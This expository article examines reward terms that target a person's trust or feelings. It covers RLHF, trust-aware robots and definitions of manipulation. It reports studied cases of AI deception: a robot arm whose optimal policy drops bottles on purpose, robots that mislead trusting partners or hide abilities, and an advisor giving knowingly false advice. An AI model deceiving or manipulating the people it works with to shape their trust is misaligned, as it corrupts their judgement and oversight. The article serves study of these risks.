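# Training objectives that reward steering a person's trust or feelings toward target levels

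## What it means to reward a state of mind

A training objective is the quantity that a training procedure pushes an AI system to increase. Usually it measures something outside a person's mind, such as games won or objects cleared from a table, but some objectives depend on the state of mind of the person interacting with the system. Researchers have designed robots that receive extra reward when a human partner comes to trust them more, and chatbots that receive more reward the better a user feels at the end of a conversation. A *mental-state term* is the part of a reward that depends on a person's trust, feelings or satisfaction, or on a measurement of them. Its *target level* is the level of that state or measurement at which the term is highest, which may be the top of the scale or an intermediate point.

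*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways in which trust goes wrong. People who trust a capable robot too little stop it from doing work it could do, and people who trust a robot too much fail to step in when it is about to make a serious mistake. A system that could bring trust to the right level would be safer and more useful. But trust can change for good or bad reasons, and a reward that depends only on the final level of trust is the same either way.

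### Rewards, policies and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The system acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The rule by which it chooses its actions is its *policy*. For a robot that works with a person over N rounds, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, write the quantity to maximise as

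J = E[x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …], with N terms in the sum.

Here xₙ is the reward in round n, E is the average over chance outcomes, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. N is the *horizon*, the number of future steps the system considers. The horizon matters a lot here because people change slowly. A system with a horizon of one step can be rewarded only for what pleases the person now. If the horizon is long, a step that brings no immediate reward can still be worth taking because it makes the person easier to please later. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system, which cannot addict anyone in a single step but could move a user toward addiction over many.

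Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of language models learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reason for the middle step is cost, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains: a model that predicts the judgement saves asking a person every time. The usual link between scores and choices, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, is

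P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The formula contains nothing about whether A is true or useful, only whether people picked it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this feedback "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". Since a preference is a report of how satisfied someone was with an output, RLHF has a mental-state term at its centre, even though few developers would describe it that way.

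### The state, the report and the behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This wording follows a definition by the engineering psychologists Lee and See that is used in much of the robotics literature. *Reliance* is what the person then does, such as taking the system's advice or letting it act. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring the two separately, since someone may trust a system highly only because it agrees with them, without having judged its advice.

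No training procedure can measure a person's attitude directly, so it relies on a *proxy measure*, something that instruments can record in its place. The proxy may be what people report or how they behave. Chen and colleagues asked participants four questions, including how much they trusted the robot overall, and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. During the task itself, their robot had to infer trust from whether the person stepped in to stop it. For feelings, designers have often used facial expressions. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a robot whose reward came from people's laughs and smiles, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a tutoring robot whose reward combined how pleased and how engaged children looked, according to software that analysed their expressions. However, people may smile out of politeness.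 If training uses a *simulated user*, a program that plays the human part, the score presumably doesn't reflect any feeling.

These measures can disagree badly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. They still followed the model 61% of the time on the fifth question, but in the survey afterwards they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They followed it partly because the fifth question was one they had already felt unsure about; in a later experiment, with people who were confident and correct at the start, the figure was 21%. Still, the first assistant's reward would have been fairly high if it were based on how often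 students followed its advice, and low if it were based on the survey.

Reported trust can also change while a related measure stays the same. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on health information in which warnings about the risks of language models lowered people's reported trust in the models on every subscale. People's confidence in their own decisions about when to rely on the models was high and did not change. A designer who wants to reward "trust" therefore has to choose which measure to record, and training will optimize for that measure.

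### The forms a mental-state term can take

Write m for the measured state of the person, whether that is trust, mood or satisfaction.

**Pay for a high level.** The simplest reward is the measurement itself, divided by the top of its scale:

r = m / m_max.

*RLVER* (2025) uses this form to train chatbots for empathy. A simulated user keeps an emotion score between 0 and 100 and updates it after each reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8.

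**Pay for each increase.** Here the reward depends on change:

r = m_after − m_before.

The social robotics review describes a storytelling robot that learned in this way from changes in a listener's engagement. With plain differences, a fall costs as much as an equal rise earns, so without discounting the total over an interaction is just the final level minus the starting level. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, use a different version, which adds a bonus λ to the task reward whenever the robot's action makes trust rise and adds nothing otherwise:

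r = r_task + λ · 1[trust rises].

The bracket equals 1 when trust rises and 0 when it does not. Because the extra term does not penalize a fall, losing trust and regaining it can produce more bonuses than holding it steady. This effect is limited because λ shrinks as the mission goes on.

**Pay for closeness to a target.** The reward is minus the distance D between the measured state and a target T:

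r = −D(m, T), for instance −(m − T)².

Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, trained a program to build tracks for a racing game. They gave it a target curve of excitement over the course of a race and penalized it by the area between that curve and the one a model predicted for a given type of player. When the target was low excitement, the program built simple, straight tracks. Control engineers have a similar aim for trust. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fits models of trust to data from 51 participants and proposes, as future work, a feedback loop that would guide a supervisor's trust "towards an appropriate equilibrium".

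**Require a minimum.** Trust can also enter as a condition on the plan:

maximise the task reward, subject to m ≥ c at every step.

In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied a related objective in a driving simulator. The car had to visit three intersections in order without the driver's trust falling below 2 on a 7-point scale, and on arrival the probability that trust was 6 or higher had to be at least 50%. The planner looked for the policy most likely to meet all these requirements. A floor like this gives a system less reason to influence the person than the other forms do, because trust above the floor earns no extra reward.

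A system can also have a reason to change someone's trust when its reward contains no mental-state term. In the table-clearing task of Chen and colleagues, the robot earned 3 points for moving a wine glass safely, lost 9 for breaking it, and got 0 if the person took over. Trust enters only through the robot's *model of the person*, which predicts how trust responds to success and failure and how likely someone with a given level of trust is to intervene. Since interventions affect the score, changing trust can affect it too. The robot thus has an *influence incentive*, a reason created by the reward to change a person's mental state (the formal conditions come later). In this task, a rise in trust affects the reward only by changing the points earned for clearing the table, whereas with a mental-state term it would affect the reward even if the table stayed as it was.

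### What counts as manipulation

An influence incentive is not in itself a reason for alarm. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless unless it did. Objectionable influence needs to be distinguished from teaching, so from here on "manipulation" means influence that works by deceiving a person, hiding what the system is doing or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving good reasons.

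That is one of several definitions. Carroll and colleagues sort them by four elements (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with each element.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour raises the reward in training. A system with an incentive to manipulate may still not do so, because with too little data or training it may never find the behaviour that raises the reward. An untrained system could also manipulate by chance, without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from training incentives, which is reason enough to study rewards.

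Requiring *intent* would rule out such accidents. Here, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, which does not imply that it has a mind. There is no agreed way to measure this. Without intent, however, the definition would include a system that does something covert and harmful once while trying out actions at random.

*Covertness* is the most contested of the four. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably required, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Recent work on chatbots often includes covertness in the definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and *CogManip* (2026) refers to "strategic and covert" influence that interferes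 with or bypasses rational deliberation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail among tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, and victims often notice these. The objection seems right. If a companion chatbot acts hurt whenever its user wants to log off, it hides nothing, but it isn't coercing the user, who remains free to leave. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

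Whether a change in someone counts as *harm* depends on who judges it and what it is compared with, since people also change without AI, often for the better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two kinds of harm. On its account, manipulation always does "process harm", because it gets around a person's ability to reason, but whether it also does "outcome harm" depends on what the person ends up believing or doing. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that tricked someone into a sensible pension plan would therefore do process harm by the study's definition, but Article 5 probably wouldn't prohibit it.

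The working definition above is based on the method of influence, so it covers open guilt trips and requires neither a bad outcome nor proof of intent. The drawback is that deciding what counts as "good reasons" or "weakness" takes judgement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which tell the viewer nothing new but which few people would condemn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an unsolved problem.

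### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers correctly 70% of the time. A user's trust in it is 0.5, meaning that the user expects about half its answers to be right. The designer rewards the assistant for closeness to a target T:

r = −(trust − T)².

Suppose the user's trust is 0.5 and the target is 0.7, the level that matches how well the system performs. Trust at this level is called *calibrated trust*. It corresponds to a gap of zero in *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the human's trust. If the assistant does nothing, its reward is −(0.5 − 0.7)² = −0.04. If it shows the user its true record, trust rises to 0.7 and the reward rises to 0. The assistant can also bring trust to 0.7 by phrasing every answer with unjustified confidence. The reward is again 0, so the training signal does not favour the honest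 method.

If an update makes the assistant worse, the user who relies on its record will still notice and trust it less, while the user who relies on its tone will stay at the fixed target of 0.7, which keeps the reward at its maximum. The reward can even favor false confidence when it raises trust faster than honesty does. Suppose the record takes two rounds to bring trust to 0.7, with trust at 0.6 in the first, while a confident tone brings it to 0.7 at once. The total undiscounted reward over the two rounds is then −0.01 for honesty and 0 for false confidence.

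Both routes have some experimental support. One earlier study reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust, while a numerical confidence score beside each prediction hardly did. Wording may affect trust more than a number does. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a confident tone can create an illusion of competence, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) treats such overconfidence as a risk in every language it tested. The honest route also requires that users can find out which answers were right, and for many everyday questions they get no such feedback. Without it, people in experiments by Jones and colleagues followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time, a difference that was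 not statistically significant.

If the target is 0.9 instead, showing the honest record still leaves trust at 0.7, which earns −(0.7 − 0.9)² = −0.04. False confidence that raises trust to 0.9 earns 0, so a training procedure that finds both policies will prefer it. A target below the true accuracy creates the opposite problem, because the reward then favors withholding the record. With T at 0.5, the user's trust is already at the target, and showing the record would lower the reward by 0.04.

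## A table-clearing robot that plans around a person's trust

The robot arm of Chen and colleagues, which earns nothing for trust itself, helps a person clear away three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the arm reaches for one of the remaining objects, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object. They share the points:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
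|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dropped bottle costs nothing because it is sealed and the person can pick it up. Participants saw these numbers before they started.

### How trust enters the plan

The planner is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects remain and whether the person stepped in, but not the person's trust, which the model places on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot keeps a probability for each of the seven levels and updates it after every step.

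Chen and colleagues fitted two formulas to data from 76 people online. One describes how trust moves:

new trust ~ Normal(α · trust + β, σ).

The values of α, β and σ depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention at the glass. In the data, trust rose after a success and held steady or fell slightly after an intervention.

The other formula describes what the person does. Let b be the chance of success that the person gives the robot, and σ(·) the logistic function from the previous section. Then

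b = σ(γ · trust + η),

P(person lets the robot carry on) = σ(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure),

with separate values of γ and η for each object. For the glass, the expression inside the second bracket is 3b − 9(1 − b), which is positive only when b is above 0.75. For the can the threshold is two-thirds, and for a bottle the expression is never negative. By this formula, someone who gives the robot an even chance with every object would stop it about 95% of the time at the glass, 73% at the can and 38% at a bottle.

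The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total score for clearing the whole table. Clearing a bottle successfully earns one point and raises the person's trust, which makes the robot more likely to earn the three points for the glass later.

The evidence that trust belongs in the second formula is fairly weak. The formula fitted people's choices better than a version in which b never changes (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), but it has at least three more free parameters. The Akaike criterion, a standard penalty for extra parameters, would cancel nearly all of the advantage. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both versions to large differences between people.

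### The experiments with people

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with a *myopic* one, which ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. Online, 201 people watched videos of the arm and chose at each step whether to step in. Another 20 people worked beside the real arm, ten with each planner. The robot never used people's answers to the trust questionnaire. The arm never dropped anything, though participants couldn't have known this in advance.

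The myopic robot took the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-based robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, its partners stepped in 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass than the myopic robot's partners. In the laboratory, with a real arm, they never stepped in at the can and stepped in 71% less often at the glass. Teams with the trust-based robot also earned significantly more points in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 in the laboratory).

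The trust-based robot reached for the glass at a better moment, but the change in average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues explain this partly by a primacy effect, in which early successes move trust more than late ones. When people let the myopic robot move the glass at the start, that success raised their trust a lot, which made up for the interventions elsewhere.

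There is little to object to in this behaviour, because the robot raised trust by doing things it could really do, and people who trusted it more were right to. The experiments don't show that a robot needs a model of trust to behave this way, since a designer could write the rule "safe objects first". They also don't separate planning for points from planning for trust. Chen and colleagues found that a robot maximising trust would behave much the same on this table. The points-maximising planner did better over 10,000 simulated runs, but the difference was too small to detect with the number of people they had.

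### Dropping bottles on purpose

The two planners come apart when the robot is bad at something. Chen and colleagues computed policies for a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. If the person lets it try, the expected score for the glass is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8,

compared with 0 if the person steps in. Low trust is now worth a lot of points. The policy that maximises expected reward starts with the can, which gives the robot information about how much the person trusts it. It then deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person will trust it less and step in at the glass.

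This behaviour appeared only after Chen and colleagues cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The reason may be that a staged failure gives up the bottle's reward, so it is worthwhile only if it makes an intervention at the glass sufficiently more likely. Ignoring any effect on the other objects, the chance of an intervention must rise by 1/7.8, or about 13 percentage points, when a bottle is worth 1 point, but by only about 4 percentage points when it is worth 0.3. Whether the robot deceives its partner therefore depends on a reward value that the designer probably chose without thinking about deception.

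The reward-maximising robot earned −1.36 points on average in simulation. The average is negative presumably because the simulated person still let it try the glass fairly often. A robot that maximised trust did worse, at −1.65. It tried the glass first, when trust was still low and the person was most likely to step in, because an intervention does little damage to trust and a broken glass does a lot. That robot gains nothing by dropping a bottle on purpose. The 0.29-point difference between the two averages is about the value of one bottle at the reduced reward, a small gain for a policy that relies on failing on purpose.

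Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people. The result follows from their model, which could be wrong about how people react to a dropped bottle. For example, a person might conclude that the robot has trouble with wet plastic and keep trusting it with glass.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five errors in ten attempts. The errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, where a success would earn them $0.50. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more, or noticeably less, than errors on hard ones. This gives some support to the idea that failing at something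 easy reduces reliance in general. The effect was modest, though. Two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, and the robot can drop at most three bottles.

### When the robot has a goal of its own

Unlike the work described so far, *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) does not assume that the person and the robot want the same result. The robot knows both objectives, while the person has to work out the robot's objective by watching it. "Trust" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. A trusting person assumes that the robot's actions simply serve its objective and are not meant to influence anyone.

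Their main example is setting a table. Both parties want plates on it and each would prefer the other to carry them. In each of two rounds, either can bring up to two plates. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end and pays a cost that grows with the square of the number it carries in a round. The robot's best plan depends on its model of the person, and Losey and Sadigh compare four:

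| The robot plans as if the person … | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by person | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| already knows its objective (Nash) | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| can be taught any objective (Optimistic) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| is rational and allows for attempts to mislead (Bayesian) | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| is trusting (Trusting) | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

These figures are for a person who starts out fairly confident, correctly, that carrying plates takes the robot little effort. With a trusting person, the robot brings one plate in the first round and then stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more plates. A rational person would not conclude this from one plate, so the robot would gain nothing by holding back.

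In the paper, "taking advantage" of a trusting person means leaving them with less reward than a rational person would get in the same position. Here the person's reward falls from 4 to 2, while the robot gains 0.4. The person's suspicion matters less when they start out very uncertain. In that case the robot can get even a rational person to carry the plates.

Misleading a trusting person does not always harm them. In a simulation where a robot and a person push a table toward a goal, the robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that it gave little weight to the goal. The person took over, and the total cost fell for both of them. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, this tactic could leave the robot worse off than a plainer strategy would.

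Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum together with a virtual robot. The robot always helped in one condition, while in the other it pushed the pendulum off balance at the start to get the person to do more of the work. The robot's reward in this study included the person's involvement, a sensible aim in rehabilitation, where robots often help too much. The researchers programmed the pushing by hand, following the trusting model, so the study tests how people react to it and does not show a robot learning to do this on its own.

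It worked as they intended, in that people applied force for more of the time, although the pendulum stayed upright for less of it. But people also drew a false conclusion about the robot's goal. On a 7-point scale, agreement that the goal was to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, while people's sense of understanding the robot hardly changed (5.45 and 5.05). This is probably the closest anyone in this line of work has come to trying deliberate failure on people, and it suggests a problem for the bottle-dropping plan, because participants took the bad performance as a sign of a different goal. Chen and colleagues' model can't represent that interpretation, since it assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them and that their trust depends mainly on its apparent ability.

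Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, found something similar when a small humanoid robot tried to damage trust during a guessing game, for instance by being mean or playing against its own teammate. Trust in the robot's morals fell significantly, but trust in its performance did not (p = 0.07). Only 14 people were left in the analysis, and the robot misbehaved openly instead of pretending to be clumsy. Still, someone who realised that the table-clearing robot was dropping bottles on purpose might well react the same way.

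### Is deliberate failure a form of calibration?

There is a reasonable argument that it is. The person overestimates the robot's ability with glass, and the dropped bottles lower that estimate, so the person's trust at the glass is better calibrated and they make a better decision. The robot makes no false statement, and since the points are shared, it gains nothing at the person's expense.

The robot can carry the bottles, but after watching it fail, the person thinks that it can't, or at least that it often won't manage. The robot has corrected the person's estimate for the glass by making their estimate for the bottles less accurate. This is hard to avoid with these formulas, because the estimates for all three objects depend on a single number for trust and so rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues say that a measure of trust with several dimensions might be more accurate. Such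 a measure would make the trade-off between the two estimates plain.

The lack of a false statement is also a weak defence against the charge of deception. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, counts behaviour and appearance as possible means of deception alongside speech, and considers *hidden state deception* the most worrying kind. His definition, which *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes, covers signals that "conceal or obscure the presence of some capacity" that the robot has. Dropping a bottle the robot could carry closely fits this definition. It also fits the definition of manipulation used here, because it influences the person by deceiving them.

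That leaves open whether the deception is wrong. Danaher notes that several roboticists and ethicists accept deception by robots when it serves a greater good, much as people accept white lies, and saving the glass is a modest good. Public opinion on the question is not clear. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to each judge one of three stories about robots. They rated hidden state deception the most deceptive and approved of it least, but in that story the robot secretly filmed a guest in a rented house. In the story people generally approved of, a robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon, to spare her distress. The purpose of the deception may have mattered more than its type. If so, people might be fairly tolerant of a robot that dropped a bottle to save a glass.

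A stronger objection is that the person never finds out. If the two clear tables together every day, the false belief about bottles persists, and the person does work that the robot could do. The planner includes that loss in its calculation only if its horizon extends past the current table. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations run *reliance drills*, in which investigators secretly insert mistakes into an AI system's advice to see whether staff notice. Like the robot's behaviour, a drill deceives people and can make them rely on the system less. But the investigators assess the risks beforehand, check for harm afterwards and debrief the staff, partly because people might otherwise over-correct and stop using good advice. They would never run a drill on a live system in a setting such as nuclear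 command. A robot that dropped the bottles and then explained why would be much closer to a drill, though presumably the explanation would make the method less effective the next time.

### What changes if the robot can speak

The arm in these studies could not speak or otherwise decline to act. It had to reach for something at every step, and it could avoid a disaster with the glass only by getting the person to step in, so deliberate failure was the best of its rather poor options.

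Suppose the designer also lets the robot ask the person to take the glass. If the person agrees and the robot clears the rest without mistakes, the team earns 3 × 0.3 + 2 = 2.9 points, compared with an average of −1.36 for staged failure. The robot would have no reason to drop a bottle, and the person would keep an accurate view of what it can carry.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested warnings from an AI assistant that advised lay people on science questions and doctors on diagnoses. When a user's trust was above 8 out of 10, the assistant gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In those cases, the warnings cut over-reliance by 10–23% and made final decisions 8–20% more accurate. Showing the reasons every time helped less, and with an overconfident assistant it left highly trusting users worse off than no warning. A ten-second pause before the final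 decision also reduced over-reliance. The study also tried a mildly deceptive message telling distrustful users that the AI was "thinking" when it was doing nothing extra, but this did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

Timing the warnings requires knowing how much the person trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users about their trust after every question, because their methods for inferring it from behaviour alone were not accurate enough. The table-clearing robot has to infer trust from behaviour. Errors in that inference matter less for a warning than for a staged failure, because a truthful warning does little harm to someone who is already cautious, while a dropped bottle makes that person's view of the robot less accurate.

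A robot can sometimes show people its real limits without speech. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) computed movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. For example, an arm that has grasped a cup too heavy to lift raises its elbow while its hand stays on the cup. In their user study, such movements helped people understand the problem and made them more willing to work with the robot again. The method is for tasks in which the hand cannot move any further, so it would need some adapting for a robot that can lift a glass but then usually drops it.

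A robot with an honest option will not always use it. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, treated revealing a robot's abilities as a choice to weigh against the best immediate action, and sometimes revealing them is not worth the time. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, show this for a robot that has the same reward as the person. In their simplest example, the pair can go for a nearby block worth 1 point or a distant one worth 2, and the person thinks there is only a 20% chance that the robot can help reach the distant one. With five steps available, the best plan for a capable robot is to head for the nearby block, exactly as an incapable one would, which leaves the person certain that the robot is incapable. Hiding an ability was the better plan more often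 when interactions were short or people learned slowly. In studies with 43 participants, people scored higher in short interactions with the robots that withheld information, and liked them about as much as the transparent ones.

Speech also lets the robot deceive people in new ways, which lose fewer points than dropping bottles. The 90% robot can truthfully say "I drop most glasses", but it would earn more points by falsely saying "I have broken every glass I ever touched" if that got more people to step in, because the reward depends only on who moved the glass and whether it broke.

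## A robot rewarded for gaining trust

The table-clearing robot could act but not speak. In the 2021 study by Guo and colleagues, a simulated robot does nothing but give advice. Its partner, also simulated, has to search 15 sites in a town, some of which hide a threat. At each site the robot goes in first, estimates the danger and recommends either wearing protective gear or going without it, and then the person decides. Putting on the gear takes time, but someone who meets a threat without it gets hurt. With the weights that Guo and colleagues give to health and time, each outcome has a cost in points:

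| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

If the chance of a threat is d, the average loss is 50 + 11d with gear and 6 + 104d without it, so wearing gear is better once d exceeds about 47%. The person has only an intelligence report from before the mission, which is usually less accurate than the robot's scan. The robot and the person share the objective of minimizing total loss, so the robot has no separate goal that misleading the person would serve, yet it still misleads them in some conditions.

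### How trust rises and falls

Guo and Yang introduced the trust model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). Trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. One parameter, α, adds up the person's good experiences with the robot, and the other, β, adds up the bad ones. Average trust is α/(α + β). After each site the parameters change as follows:

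(α, β) → (α + 10, β) if the advice was right,

(α, β) → (α, β + 20) if the advice was wrong.

Advice to wear gear is right if there turns out to be a threat, and advice to go without it is right if there isn't, whether or not the person followed the advice.

A person who starts at (100, 50) has an average trust of 100/150, or 0.667. One success raises this to 110/160, or 0.688, and one failure lowers it to 100/170, or 0.588, so the failure moves trust nearly four times as far. A person who starts at (50, 100) has an average trust of 0.333, which a success raises to 0.375 and a failure lowers to 0.294. These steps get smaller as the person gains experience.

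The robot can't always be right, because the threats are partly random. If it had the exact danger level for every site and always went with the more likely outcome, it would be right about 75% of the time. Since failures count double, trust would settle at 7.5/(7.5 + 5) = 0.6. An honest robot in this model therefore earns less trust than its accuracy warrants, so a reward for raising trust is less likely to raise it too far.

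### Two kinds of distrust

The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what the person does otherwise. In the *disuse* model, the person ignores the robot and decides based on the intelligence report. In the *reverse-psychology* model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose the robot finds a danger of only 6%. Wearing gear would lose about 51 points on average, and going without would lose about 12. A reverse-psychology person whose trust is one third follows the robot's recommendation a third of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If the robot honestly recommends going without gear, the expected loss is 37.9 points. If it recommends gear, the expected loss is 25.0 points, so the bad advice reduces the expected loss by almost 13 points.

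More generally, let t be trust and G the number of points saved when the person makes the better choice, which is about 38 here. At a single site, honest advice beats false advice by

(2t − 1) · G for a reverse-psychology person,

t · G for a person who ignores the robot.

The first expression is negative whenever trust is below 0.5, while the second is never negative. When a person ignores the robot, they make the same choice whatever it recommends, so false advice has an effect only when they follow it, and then it can only do damage.

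Planning ahead makes the problem worse. A recommendation to wear gear at 6% danger will turn out wrong 94% of the time, which lowers trust and makes the person more likely to reverse the next recommendation. In the policies that Guo and colleagues computed for a reverse-psychology person, very low trust was worth about as much to the robot as very high trust, since both make the person predictable. Except at the last site, the robot gave false advice when trust was slightly above 0.5, because failures move trust faster than successes do, so low trust was quicker to reach.

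This is a plainer case of deception than the dropped bottles, since the robot recommends what it has calculated to be the worse choice. It fits the definition of manipulation used here even though the person loses fewer points as a result. Guo and colleagues warn that the person may eventually stop using the robot.

It isn't clear how many people would behave like this. The study cites research on reverse psychology between people, not between people and machines. The model also depends on having only two options. With five routes, knowing that someone will avoid the recommended one doesn't reveal which of the others they will take.

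### Paying for each gain in trust

Guo and colleagues tried to remove the false advice with a trust-seeking term, the shrinking bonus λ from the first section. The robot receives it whenever its advice is right, and at site k it is worth

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)).

The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. In the 6% example, honest advice earns the bonus 94% of the time and false advice 6% of the time. At the first site, honest advice therefore earns about 27 more bonus points on average than false advice, which is more than the 13 points the robot loses by being honest. At the fifth site, it earns only 5 more.

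They then simulated 10,000 missions for each combination of settings. These are the results for a robot with an accurate scan and a person who really does follow the reverse-psychology model:

| Trust at the start | Trust-seeking term | Average task score | Average trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | No | −798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | Yes | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | No | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Yes | −833 | 0.35 |

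When trust started high, the term changed the score by only 3 points, which could be chance. It lowered the score by 65 points, or about 8%, when trust started low. In that case, trust ended 0.13 higher than it did without the term, but barely above where it began.

Under the update rule, final trust of 0.22 in the low-trust missions corresponds roughly to the robot being right at 4 of the 15 sites, and 0.35 to being right at 8. An honest robot would be right at about 11, so the term seems to have removed only about half of the false advice. Final trust varied much more between missions with the term than without it (standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.05), perhaps because the robot became honest in some missions and not in others.

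A more accurate scan doesn't help a manipulative robot earn trust. Without the term, and with low initial trust, the robot with an accurate scan ended with slightly less trust (0.22) than one with a poor scan (0.24), presumably because it could predict more reliably which advice would turn out wrong.

The results also depend heavily on whether the robot has the right model of the person. If it assumes reverse psychology but the person ignores advice they don't trust (disuse), the team starts from low trust and scores −809 without the trust-seeking term and −763 with it. A robot that correctly assumes disuse scores −711 with no trust term at all, and ends with a trust of 0.48. Correcting the assumption about people helped more here than changing the reward. The opposite mistake also hurts the score, since a robot that assumes disuse scores −878 with a reverse-psychology person. But a designer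 who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet has little reason to assume reverse psychology, which is the stranger model and leads the robot to give false advice.

### Payments that cancel out

Rewarding gains without penalizing losses is a known mistake in reinforcement learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

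The same thing can happen when trust is measured on a scale with a maximum. If a person's trust is already 7 out of 7, a robot that earns one bonus for every point gained earns no more bonuses by continuing to work well. If it makes a mistake that lowers trust to 5 and then wins back a point in each of the next two rounds, it earns two bonuses.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's lecture presents, gave a general remedy. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state of the task. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

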